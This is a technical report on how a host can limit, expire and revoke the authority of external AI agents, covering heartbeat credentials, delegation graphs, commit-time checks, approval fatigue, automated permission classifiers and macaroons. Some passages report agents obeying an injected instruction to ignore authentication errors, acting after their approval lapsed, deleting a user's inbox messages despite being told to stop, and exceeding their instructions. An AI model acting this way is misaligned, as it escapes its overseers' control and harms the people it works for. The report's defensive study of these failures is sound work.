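### Certificates that expire within days

Topalovic and colleagues proposed letting certificates expire after four days, about as long as browsers were already storing OCSP responses. A site would still buy a year's service, but the certificate authority would give it a web address for downloading short-lived certificates. A program on the site's server would fetch a new one every day, so if one attempt failed, the site would have a few days to fix the problem. To revoke a certificate, the authority would stop issuing new ones. This would work with existing browsers because they show a warning and block the page when a certificate has expired, even though they accept a certificate when a revocation check goes unanswered.

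Under the proposal, a thief who steals a site's key can still use it until the current certificate expires. An attacker who keeps the authority offline for several days can bring down the sites that depend on it, and a computer whose clock is off by a week will reject valid certificates. Short lifetimes also don't help if an attacker takes over a root authority, whose signature browsers trust directly. Topalovic and colleagues would therefore combine short-lived certificates with the list of bad certificates that Google distributes through Chrome's software updates. An attacker would have to block those updates continuously, which is harder than blocking a single revocation check.

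The industry has since moved the same way, though more slowly. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime of public web certificates in stages:

| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 (in force now) | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
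| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Even 47 days is nearly twelve times the certificate lifetime that Topalovic and colleagues proposed. It would be far too long for the quoting agent's token, because the token lets its holder spend money. A web certificate confirms a name, which seldom changes.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

With short lifetimes, the holder has to keep fetching new credentials from a server, which may be out of reach. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a credential that may last a whole day but works only alongside a recent signal, the *heartbeat*, from a supervising "parent" agent. The design has four steps:

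1. The parent derives a key for each "child" agent and issues it a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends the result to its children.
3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures and the tie to the parent, and refuses the child if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.

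An operator stops the children by stopping the parent. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00 and the operator stops the parent a moment later. The service accepts that heartbeat during its own 10-second period and the next three, so the children lose access at 10:00:40. In general, the delay is at most *W* + Δ + *ε*, where *W* is the maximum permitted age of a heartbeat (30 seconds here), Δ is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and *ε* is the error between the clocks. Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds with these settings. The cut-off works even when the network is down, because the service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

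Deochake, who works for the security vendor SentinelOne, describes this as a 90-fold improvement over an OAuth token that lasts an hour and can't be revoked. Compared with a fifteen-minute token, the improvement is about 22-fold. The enforcement point that polled every five seconds was faster than the heartbeat as long as its network worked. Heartbeats are therefore most useful where services often lose contact with the issuer, which probably doesn't describe a wholesaler that runs both on its own premises.

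In a test with real agents, Deochake killed the parent of five worker agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With one-hour tokens, the workers made another 175 tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. With heartbeats, on settings that allowed a delay of up to 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. In another test, a worker obeyed an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on, but the service refused all ten of its calls.

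Lost heartbeats cause few wrongful refusals, because a child loses access only after missing four in a row. In a simulation with 10 per cent of heartbeats lost, services refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests. Slow clocks are a bigger problem. If the service's clock runs 30 seconds behind, the children keep access for up to 70 seconds. The worst case is theft of the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then again needs a revocation message that reaches every service.

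For an external agent, it also matters who sends the heartbeat. A supplier that sends it can stop its own sub-agents quickly, but a hostile supplier will keep sending it. The wholesaler would have to send the heartbeat itself and stop when it no longer wants the agent.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) reverses the direction in a design for scientific computing clusters. The supervised machine sends a signed report on its own condition, and coordinators grant it a lease if the report is clean or evict it if the report is bad. The machine counts the lease from when it sent the report, minus a safety margin, so a slow reply shortens its access instead of extending it. This suits machines whose hardware the operator controls, but the wholesaler has much less reason to rely on reports from the supplier's machines.

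### Revoking one link among several

An agent may have access for more than one reason. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing department and its warehouse each authorise the quoting agent to read the stock tables. The quoting agent passes some of its work to a haulier's agent that prices deliveries. The purchasing department then withdraws its authorisation, but the warehouse still wants the service.

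Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out who should lose access in such a case. They treat the delegations as a graph, with agents as points and each delegation as a link, and assume that an agent keeps its authority as long as one valid path connects it to an original source. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents with such a path in the graph *G*. If someone revokes the link *e*, the agents that should lose access are

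*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*).

In the example, neither agent should lose access, because the warehouse's authorisation still supports both. A system that cancels everything below the revoked link would cut both off. A system that searches only one company's records can make the opposite mistake and leave the haulier's agent with access after the quoting agent has lost its last authorisation.

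Revoking several links at once needs a joint calculation. If the purchasing department and the warehouse both withdraw their authorisation of an agent, and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it treats the other authorisation as still valid each time and doesn't cut the agent off. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 combinations of links in randomly generated graphs. In about 21 per cent of them, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have been cut off.

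VERA lets a service check which agents lose access after a revocation without asking a central server. The delegating party signs each delegation link, and the receiving party signs a complete list of the links it has accepted, so that nobody can hide one. To revoke a link, the delegating party signs a notice and adds it to a log that reveals deletions. It then sends out a list of the agents that lose access, with evidence. The evidence includes an unbroken path of signed links for each agent that keeps access. For each agent that loses access, it includes the signed list of incoming links. The service checks that every agent in the graph appears in exactly one of these two groups.

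Liu and colleagues ran 500 executions of workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In 320 cases they withdrew one link from an agent that had another valid path. VERA preserved the agent's access every time, whereas cancelling everything below the link removed it every time. For a graph of 2,000 agents, working out who loses access took 2.15 milliseconds and checking the evidence took 464 milliseconds. VERA makes revocation more precise, but revocation still depends on the notice arriving. The researchers didn't build or measure that delivery, so neither figure is the delay before an agent loses access.

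Whether one valid path should be enough also depends on why someone revoked the link. The rule makes sense if the purchasing department has merely stopped using the service, but if the department has found out that an attacker controls the agent, the warehouse's authorisation should not keep it running. Li and Feigenbaum discuss a similar case with certificates and argue that a revocation should cancel one certificate and nothing else, since otherwise any issuer could veto the others. The wholesaler needs such a veto when an agent is hijacked, so it should have one command that withdraws a single authorisation and another that blocks the agent altogether.

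*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes how a host, before withdrawing an authorisation, can check a running job against the authorisation that will remain and move the job to it in one step. The job then continues without relying on the withdrawn authorisation.

### An order at minute 9

Ending a grant stops new requests, but earlier ones may not have taken effect yet. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) therefore counts authority as ended only when it can produce no new permissions and no permission already issued can still lead to a forbidden effect.

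Suppose the quoting agent has a ten-minute grant that starts at 10:00. At 10:09 it orders 50 cases of lemonade at 20 euros each. The enforcement point finds the grant valid, sets aside 1,000 euros of the spending limit and puts the order in a queue, because the ledger is busy. The grant expires at 10:10, and the ledger reaches the order at 10:12.

Checking the time again before the ledger enters the order would catch the expiry. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a fuller check at the *commit*, the last point at which the system can still withhold the effect. The ledger would also confirm that nobody has revoked the grant, that it covers this exact order and that the facts behind the approval still hold. The ledger has to check and write in one indivisible operation, or a revocation could arrive between the two.

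Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that a host can't rely on the agent to check that its authorisation still holds. He gave five language models tasks in which an approval lapsed or the facts behind it changed partway through, and told them the authorisation rule. Without a notice of the change, all five went ahead in most cases, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. Prompt notices prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In a set of coding tasks, a publishing service that checked only whether the files had changed released all twelve updates whose approval the owner had withdrawn, while a service that checked the approval at the commit released none. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average.

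Under this rule, the ledger rejects the lemonade order at 10:12. The enforcement point releases the 1,000 euros, and the agent has to obtain a new grant and order again. This is safe but rather harsh, since the agent ordered in time and was delayed only by the wholesaler's own ledger. Santos-Grueiro's design offers an alternative when one service approves actions and another carries them out. At 10:09 the approval service issues a *reservation* that covers only this order, works once and expires at, say, 10:15. The ledger uses up the reservation when it enters the order, so the order succeeds at 10:12 but would fail at 10:16.

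The reservation also creates a gap. If the buyer revokes the grant at 10:11 and the ledger checks only the reservation, the order still goes through. The wholesaler should probably treat expiry and revocation differently. An order placed before the grant expires at 10:10 can stand, because expiry doesn't suggest a problem. Revocation usually means that something is wrong, so it should also cancel the agent's reservations and remove its orders from the queue.

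By 10:13 the order is in the ledger and on its way to the supplier, and neither check can help. The wholesaler could have held every order for half an hour to give staff time to stop a bad one, but this would have delayed the good orders too, and it only works if somebody reviews them. The wholesaler can now only try a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a cancellation or a return. It has to do this under its own authority, because the agent no longer has any. An honest supplier may cancel the order for free at 10:13 and charge for the return journey once the lorry has left, but a dishonest one may refuse both the cancellation and the return.

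### Processes, code and memory

A program or session that the agent started can also outlive the grant. If the host checks the agent's authority only when a database session opens, a session opened at 10:05 may stay open all afternoon. The host can close that session when the grant ends if it records every session and process under the grant number. It can't stop a sub-agent running on the supplier's machines, but it can refuse that sub-agent's requests.

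*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to revoke access for agents that copy or rewrite themselves. The host records all the ancestors of each new version. When someone revokes an ancestor, the host adds it to a permanent list and refuses any later request from a version with a listed ancestor. A copy that was offline during the revocation therefore fails at its next request. The method works only if the host has registered every copy and checks every protected action.

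Installed code is harder to deal with because it may no longer need the agent's authority. Suppose the wholesaler had also let the agent upload a script that imports price lists, and the wholesaler's own system runs it every night. The script runs with the system's authority, so revoking the agent's grant doesn't stop it. The host could check before each run that the agent's grant is still live and that nobody has altered the script since its approval. This would also stop useful scripts whenever a grant expires, so somebody would have to review and adopt the ones the wholesaler wants to keep.

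Restoring a backup removes the script, but if the backup includes the authorisation server's records from the previous night, a grant that a buyer revoked this morning may become valid again, with its spending total back at an earlier figure. Zhu and Wang avoid this by keeping revocations and spent budgets in a ledger that nobody can roll back. An agent restored from an old copy counts as a new version and needs a new authorisation, even if its code is identical.

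An agent can also leave false information behind. The quoting agent might add a note to an order stating that the wholesaler has approved all future price rises. If the wholesaler has an AI assistant that saves the note in its memory, the assistant may act on it months after the grant has ended. The wholesaler can label every stored entry with the grant it arrived under, then delete or review all of that grant's entries after revoking it. But the assistant may already have used the note in an unlabelled summary or decision, which staff would have to trace by hand.

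### Data that has already left

None of these remedies can take back data. If the agent copied the three stock tables at 10:02, the supplier still has them after the grant ends, and Santos-Grueiro states that his commit-time check cannot protect information already disclosed. The host has to decide what to share before it sends the data, and it can reduce the loss by sending less. For example, it could give the agent only the rows for products that this supplier sells, or answer a question about one product instead of releasing the table.

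Some disclosures lose their value with time or after a change. A password is worthless once the wholesaler replaces it, and quantities on hand are out of date within days. Reorder levels stay useful longer because they show how the wholesaler buys. The wholesaler could change them only by running its warehouse differently, and the supplier would still know how it used to buy. The wholesaler can ask the supplier to delete its copy, and a contract may require it, but the wholesaler cannot check that every copy is gone.

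## Why trust should lapse when nobody is supervising

When the quoting agent's grant comes up for renewal, a buyer at the wholesaler can look at the morning's orders and either extend it or refuse. But she may be at lunch, and the host needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. It could leave the agent's access in place until someone objects, or end the access until someone approves. The argument for ending it runs as follows:

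1. Evidence that an agent is sound loses its value over time.
2. The supervisor may be absent, overloaded or cut off.
3. An agent that keeps its access without a check therefore keeps it on old evidence.
4. Refusing a sound agent usually costs less than letting a compromised one continue.

If all four conditions hold, a grant of trust should lapse unless someone renews it. "Compromised" here covers any agent that no longer behaves as it did when the host tested it, whether an attacker has hijacked it or its owner has replaced it.

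### Evidence goes stale

A test gives the wholesaler evidence only about the program tested, and the supplier may have replaced that program since. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change.

Suppose compromises arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that the agent is still uncompromised *t* hours after a test is then e^(−*rt*). If *r* is 0.001, an average of one compromise per thousand hours, the probability is 97.6 per cent after a day, 84.5 per cent after a week and 36.5 per cent after six weeks. Nobody knows the true rate for a supplier's agent, but the probability falls over time at any rate above zero.

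Six quiet weeks should raise the buyer's confidence only to the extent that harm would have shown. After a week at the rate above, the agent has a 15.5 per cent chance of being compromised. If a compromised agent would have caused a complaint by then with probability 0.8, and a sound one never would, the absence of complaints lowers the figure to 3.5 per cent. If the probability of a complaint is only 0.1, the figure falls only to 14 per cent. Over-ordering is easy to notice because the warehouse has to find room for the goods. Copying the stock tables may leave no sign that anyone would notice, so a track record can count in an agent's favour only if somebody examines it.

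### Supervisors are often elsewhere

Many people use agents so that they can leave them to work unsupervised. *Running auto mode in production*, by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in only when he needs to, though he still reviews work that affects other teams. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

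Even a supervisor who is present may react too slowly or have no working way to intervene. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, notes that an agent can read a table and send it to an outside address before controls tuned for human activity react. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to.

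The host can't tell whether a buyer is silent because she is content, because she is ill, or because her network connection has failed. Requiring her to actively renew the agent's trust lets the host tell a contented buyer from an absent one. It also stops an attacker from prolonging the agent's access by cutting her off. Renewal takes a little of her time, and a good agent may lose access if she is content but does nothing.

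### When old evidence is good enough

A hijacked agent can pass the enforcement point's checks as easily as a sound one, so the evidence for trusting an agent can be old even when every request is checked.

A better objection is that old evidence is often adequate. The wholesaler could reasonably let an agent read its public catalogue for a year after one test. This objection affects how long a grant should last, but not whether it should lapse if nobody renews it, because even a year-long grant needs a decision at the end of the year.

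The harder question is who decides how recent a certificate must be. Rivest left this to whoever accepts the certificate, but other researchers have objected that an online shop has more to lose from a bad certificate than the customers who accept it, whose liability for card fraud is limited. Li and Feigenbaum reply that a single fraud does the shop only limited damage, and that if an insurer covers the customer's risk, it can demand proof that the customer followed its rules. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, likewise leaves the final decision to the party relying on a promise, which must allow for the promise being broken. In the example, the wholesaler pays for bad orders and the supplier profits from them, so the supplier shouldn't set the lifetime.

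### Refusing is usually the cheaper mistake

People usually notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a wrongful permission, because the supplier complains. The two errors also usually differ in how much harm they do.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is compromised, *d* the damage it then does per hour, and *w* the hourly cost of keeping out a sound agent. If nobody is available to check, allowing the agent costs *pd* an hour on average and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*w*. Refusal is therefore cheaper when

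*p* > *w* / (*w* + *d*).

The wholesaler has several days' stock, so an hour without the agent might cost it 1 euro. If a compromised agent would order 2,000 euros of useless goods an hour, refusing the agent is cheaper once *p*, the probability that it is compromised, exceeds 0.05 per cent. At a rate of one compromise per thousand hours, *p* reaches that level half an hour after the last check.

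The result reverses if refusal is expensive. Suppose the agent runs the heating in a block of flats in January, and an hour without it costs 20,000 euros. With the same *d*, the host should refuse only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that the agent is compromised. (A hijacked heating agent could probably do far more than 2,000 euros of damage an hour, which would lower that threshold.)

Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* describes an attack in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, where attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection with traffic. The heaters lost contact with their central service and kept restarting to restore it until the heating shut down. Only after a freezing week did someone disconnect them by hand and put them behind a firewall. Massacci also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019, in which software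 acting on faulty sensor data overrode pilots who were trying to regain control. He argues that the designers of the 1970s could treat refusal as safe because their systems only gave out information, so a person who was refused a file was no worse off than before. The same reasoning does not hold for an aircraft, where a person who is refused control may die.

The Finnish case is a particular problem for a lapse rule, because the heaters stopped working after they lost contact with the system they reported to. Anyone who could block that contact could turn off the heating. Similarly, if a host ends every grant when its supervisor is unreachable, an attacker could end them all by blocking contact with the supervisor.

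### What should happen when a grant lapses

The host can avoid much of this harm by deciding beforehand what a lapse will remove. If an outside agent adjusts the dose from a hospital's infusion pump, it should lose only the power to change the dose when its grant runs out. The pump should keep running at the last rate, within limits that a doctor has set, and sound an alarm so that a nurse can take over.

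A monitoring service, however, needs to keep some of its access after its grant expires. Suppose an agent monitors the temperature of the wholesaler's cold store, and its grant expires at two in the morning. Ending all its access would leave the food unmonitored. The host could let the agent keep reading the thermometer and sending alarms, which would be of little use to a hijacker, but withdraw its permission to change the temperature or call out a repair firm.

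*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about robots. Stopping at once can be dangerous if the robot is balancing or carrying a load, so the survey recommends a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task. Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause errors. For example, an agent recording a stock transfer between two warehouses may lose access after subtracting 40 cases from one and before adding them to the other, leaving the records 40 cases short. The host can prevent this by making the two changes a single operation, or by undoing the first if the second doesn't follow.

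A short grant lifetime is unsuitable for tasks that have no safe reduced state and nobody close enough to take over. For these, the host needs a second supervisor or should keep the task away from external agents altogether. For ordering lemonade, and for most business tasks in which a delay does little harm, a grant should end if nobody renews it.

### How long a grant should last

The calculation below estimates how often someone should have to renew a grant. It is this report's own, and its inputs are invented. A compromise arrives at rate *r* per hour and does damage *d* per hour until a check catches it. The grant lasts *T* hours, each renewal costs *c*, and the check at renewal catches an existing compromise with probability *q*.

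A compromise can begin at any point in a lifetime, so on average *T*/2 passes before the next check. It takes 1/*q* checks on average to catch it, and every check after the first adds another *T*. The mean exposure is therefore

*T*/2 + (1/*q* − 1)*T* = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2).

A perfect check leaves a compromised agent at work for half a lifetime on average. If the check catches only half of all compromises, the average is one and a half lifetimes. As long as compromises are rare, the total cost per hour is about

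*c*/*T* + *rdT*(1/*q* − 1/2).

The first part is the cost of checking, which falls as *T* grows. The second is the expected damage, which rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, and that gives the best lifetime:

*T* = √( *c* / (*rd*(1/*q* − 1/2)) ).

Let *r* be 0.001 and *d* 2,000 euros, as before, and suppose each check costs 1 euro, or about two minutes of a buyer's time. The best lifetime is then 1 hour if *q* is 1 and about 35 minutes if *q* is 0.5.

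| Lifetime | Cost per hour if *q* = 1 | Cost per hour if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | €12.08 | €12.25 |
| 15 minutes | €4.25 | €4.75 |
| 35 minutes | €2.30 | €3.46 |
| 1 hour | €2.00 | €4.00 |
| 8 hours | €8.13 | €24.13 |

The eight-hour figures are too high for the wholesaler, because the grant's 5,000-euro limit would stop this kind of loss after two and a half hours. The model also assumes that the agent is equally likely to go wrong at any time, although the risk is probably higher than usual when the supplier updates it.

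The wholesaler can only guess at *r*, but the square root reduces the effect of a bad guess. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the chosen lifetime is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is 25 per cent above the minimum.

### Renewal without a check

When a server renews tokens automatically, nobody checks whether the agent can still be trusted, so *q* is zero and the exposure in the formula has no limit. A compromised agent then keeps its access until the deadline for the whole task, just as it would with a single eight-hour token.

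Even with automatic renewal, a thief who has only a copied token can use it for at most fifteen minutes. The wholesaler could therefore renew tokens automatically every fifteen minutes to limit theft, and require a real check every hour to guard against compromise.

Neither interval reduces damage that takes seconds. Suppose every compromise also causes an immediate loss of *F* euros, because the hijacked agent copies the stock tables in its first minute. This adds *rF* to the hourly cost whatever the lifetime, so the best value of *T* doesn't change. If *F* is 3,000 euros, the wholesaler loses an extra 3 euros an hour on average, whether grants last five minutes or eight hours. Only limits on what the agent can reach reduce that loss.

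### Why people approve almost everything

In the model, *q* is fixed, but a person's attention depends on how often they are asked for approval. *Approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar. Silverlock gives the example of Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped noticing the prompts.

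Recent data on coding agents show the same habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it followed 50 or more requests.

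The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these requests. Still, indifference alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the testers had no more at stake at the start than later.

Yan's results are less bleak. She gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. This may be partly because the approval requests described consequences in plain language, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass, while a developer often sees only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling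 files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request told the user too little. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but lets any code in the script run. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

Letting people write rules in advance didn't solve the problem in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant acted, and then they usually approved. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions.

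Fatigue affects how long trust should last, because reviewers who check more often may catch less. Suppose a buyer checks an agent every hour and has a 17 per cent chance of catching a compromise at each check. A compromise then lasts 5.4 hours on average before she catches it. If she checks every fifteen minutes, and the extra requests lower her catch rate to 5 per cent, the average is 4.9 hours. She does four times as many checks to reduce the exposure by about a tenth. These catch rates come from dangerous commands in a coding test and may not apply to renewals, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of reviewers who tire, where a policy that refers more actions to people can be less safe than one that refers fewer.

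It probably helps to ask people fewer, broader questions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject plans as much for taste as for safety, but they evidently read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. The wholesaler could show the buyer one summary of the morning's orders next to the week's sales instead of an approval button for each token.

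### When an automated check counts as supervision

If people can't review every renewal, a program may have to. The program counts as supervision only if it runs outside the agent, checks fresh evidence and can refuse to renew. The server that confirms a grant is still in force runs outside the agent but doesn't check any new evidence about it.

A check that can only flag problems is also weak. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model screened the actions first and flagged all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who still approved 46 per cent of them.

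The check must also be hard for the agent to influence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each risky action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the designers removed the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. They also removed the agent's tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The wholesaler could likewise give its check the quantities, prices and sales figures but withhold any remarks the quoting agent attaches to an order.

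In the test with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It did less well on a subtler set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. It missed 17 per cent of these, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check's classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

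The system's designers also had to choose between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 it should have blocked. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. Using both stages suits a programmer who hates interruptions, but a wholesaler with several days' stock might prefer the stricter first stage alone, because a wrongful refusal would do it little harm.

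An automated check is also cheap enough to run often. If it caught 89 per cent of compromises and cost one cent, the formula would give a best lifetime of about five minutes and a total cost of 22 cents an hour. This estimate is optimistic, because a hijacked agent that orders slightly too much of everything is harder to detect than one that issues a blatantly dangerous command. If the check misses the same trick every time, repeating it helps less than the formula implies.

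The host also needs a rule for when the check fails or cannot resolve a case. When Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is available, the system ends the process.

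## How authority is passed on from agent to agent

The quoting agent may use other agents. To price a delivery, it might ask a haulier's agent, which might ask a mapping company's agent for distances. The haulier's agent may need to read the wholesaler's quantities on hand to choose a lorry of the right size. The wholesaler has never dealt with the haulier and may not know that it is involved.

The easiest way for the quoting agent to give the haulier's agent access would be to hand over its own token, along with its key if the token needs one, but this would also let the haulier's agent place orders. The quoting agent could instead fetch the figures itself and pass them on, though every request would have to go through it. It could also get a narrower token for the haulier's agent, either by asking the wholesaler's authorisation server through the token exchange described earlier or by making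 one from its own token without contacting the wholesaler.

*Attenuation* means passing on a grant that may be narrower than the original but never wider. The quoting agent's token must permit every request that the haulier's token permits. An authorisation server can check this when it issues the new token. If the quoting agent makes the token itself, the wholesaler needs another way to verify that nobody has widened it.

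### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token for passing on authority. A macaroon carries a list of *caveats*, conditions that a request must satisfy. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a caveat, but later holders cannot remove it.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the wholesaler makes a macaroon for grant 4471 and keeps a secret key *K* for it:

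1. The wholesaler computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "grant 4471").
2. It adds a time limit, using *s*₀ as the key: *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "before 10:10").
3. It gives the quoting agent both pieces of text and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
4. The quoting agent adds its own caveat, using *s*₁ as the key: *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only read quantities on hand").
5. It gives the haulier's agent all three pieces of text and *s*₂, but not *s*₁.

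When the haulier's agent sends a request, the wholesaler starts from *K*, recomputes the chain from the text and compares the result with *s*₂. If they match, it checks the request against every caveat. If the haulier's agent deletes the last caveat, then to match the shorter text it needs *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. Changing "before 10:10" to "before 18:00" fails for the same reason. Adding a caveat that allows orders has no effect, because the request must still satisfy the one that allows only reading.

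Macaroons are fast to make and check. In the researchers' measurements, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for a signature made with RSA, a common public-key method. But only the wholesaler can check its macaroons, because the check requires *K*, and anyone with *K* could make a macaroon with any caveats they liked. A public-key version avoids this but is slower. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it. Madden (2024) says a macaroon can include the OAuth field that ties a token to a key as a caveat, but cautions that macaroons have no formal standard.

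A caveat can also require evidence from another service. Suppose the supplier wants the haulier's agent to have access only while it is logged in at the haulier. The quoting agent creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one readable by the haulier's login service and the other by the wholesaler. If the agent is logged in, the login service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which may last only a minute. The haulier's agent sends both macaroons with its request, and the wholesaler can check them without contacting the login service. A host can use the same method to revoke access, by requiring recent confirmation from a revocation service.

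Macaroons prevent an agent from widening a grant, but they don't require it to narrow the grant before passing it on. A careless or hostile quoting agent can give the haulier's agent an exact copy of its own macaroon. The wholesaler should therefore assume that any agent working for the supplier can do everything the original grant allows. The caveats the quoting agent adds mainly protect the supplier from its own helpers.

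### Nested lifetimes

An agent can't use attenuation to make a grant last longer. Suppose the wholesaler issues a ten-minute grant at 10:00, and at 10:07 the quoting agent passes it on with the caveat "before 10:17". The original caveat, "before 10:10", still applies, so the haulier's agent has access for three minutes. If *e*₀ is the original expiry time and holders add the expiry times *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the macaroon expires at

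min(*e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ).

Madden gives the same rule for macaroons used as OAuth tokens. If the haulier's agent passes its macaroon to the mapping agent at 10:09 with a five-minute limit, the mapping agent can use it for only one minute, because the original expires at 10:10. Token exchange doesn't enforce this rule by itself.

Renewing the quoting agent's grant at 10:10 doesn't extend the haulier's access, because the haulier's macaroon still contains the old time limit. The quoting agent has to make the haulier a new one. So if the wholesaler stops renewing the grant, every agent further down the chain loses access by 10:10, and the wholesaler doesn't have to find or notify any of them. However, a helper hired late may run out of time before it finishes its work. The quoting agent can avoid this by renewing its own grant before it delegates.

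### One limit for several agents

Suppose the quoting agent divides its ordering among three sub-agents, for drinks, food and cleaning products, and gives each a macaroon with the original limit of 5,000 euros. No macaroon exceeds the original limit, but if the host keeps a separate total for each one, the three sub-agents can spend 15,000 euros between them. Attenuation only prevents a token from allowing more than the one it came from, so it doesn't limit what several tokens allow together.

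The quoting agent could split the money, with 2,000 euros each for drinks and food and 1,000 for cleaning products, but the drinks agent might then have an order refused while money for cleaning products goes unspent. The host could instead keep one total for all three. It can count all spending under grant 4471 because every macaroon made from the original carries that number, which nobody can change without breaking the chain of codes. With a shared total, a single faulty sub-agent could use up the whole 5,000 euros, so the host could also cap each one at, say, 2,500.

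In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026), an independent researcher, has a gateway run by the host narrow each grant. The gateway records the chain of agents leading back to the person who started the task. Each time one agent delegates to another, the gateway keeps only the permissions that both the delegating agent's scope and the new agent's role allow, and it merges the two lists of forbidden combinations.

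Muruaga proves that an agent's *blast radius*, the set of resources it can reach within its budget, never grows from one agent to the next. The host gives each resource *r* a harm score *b*(*r*) between 0 and 1. If agent *i* has the resources *R*ᵢ in its scope, a budget of *B*ᵢ and a count *c*ᵢ of budget already used, it can reach the resources in *R*ᵢ for which

*b*(*r*) ≤ *B*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ.

An agent lower in the chain has no more resources in scope and no larger budget than the agent above it, and its usage count starts from what that agent has already used. It therefore can't access anything that the agent above it can't.

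Suppose an agent has used 0.2 of its budget of 1, which leaves 0.8. With Muruaga's default settings, a sub-agent has a budget of 0.7 and inherits the 0.2 already used, which leaves 0.5. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.78 for sending an e-mail outside the company and 0.40 for a shared team document, so the first agent can reach both, but the sub-agent can reach only the document.

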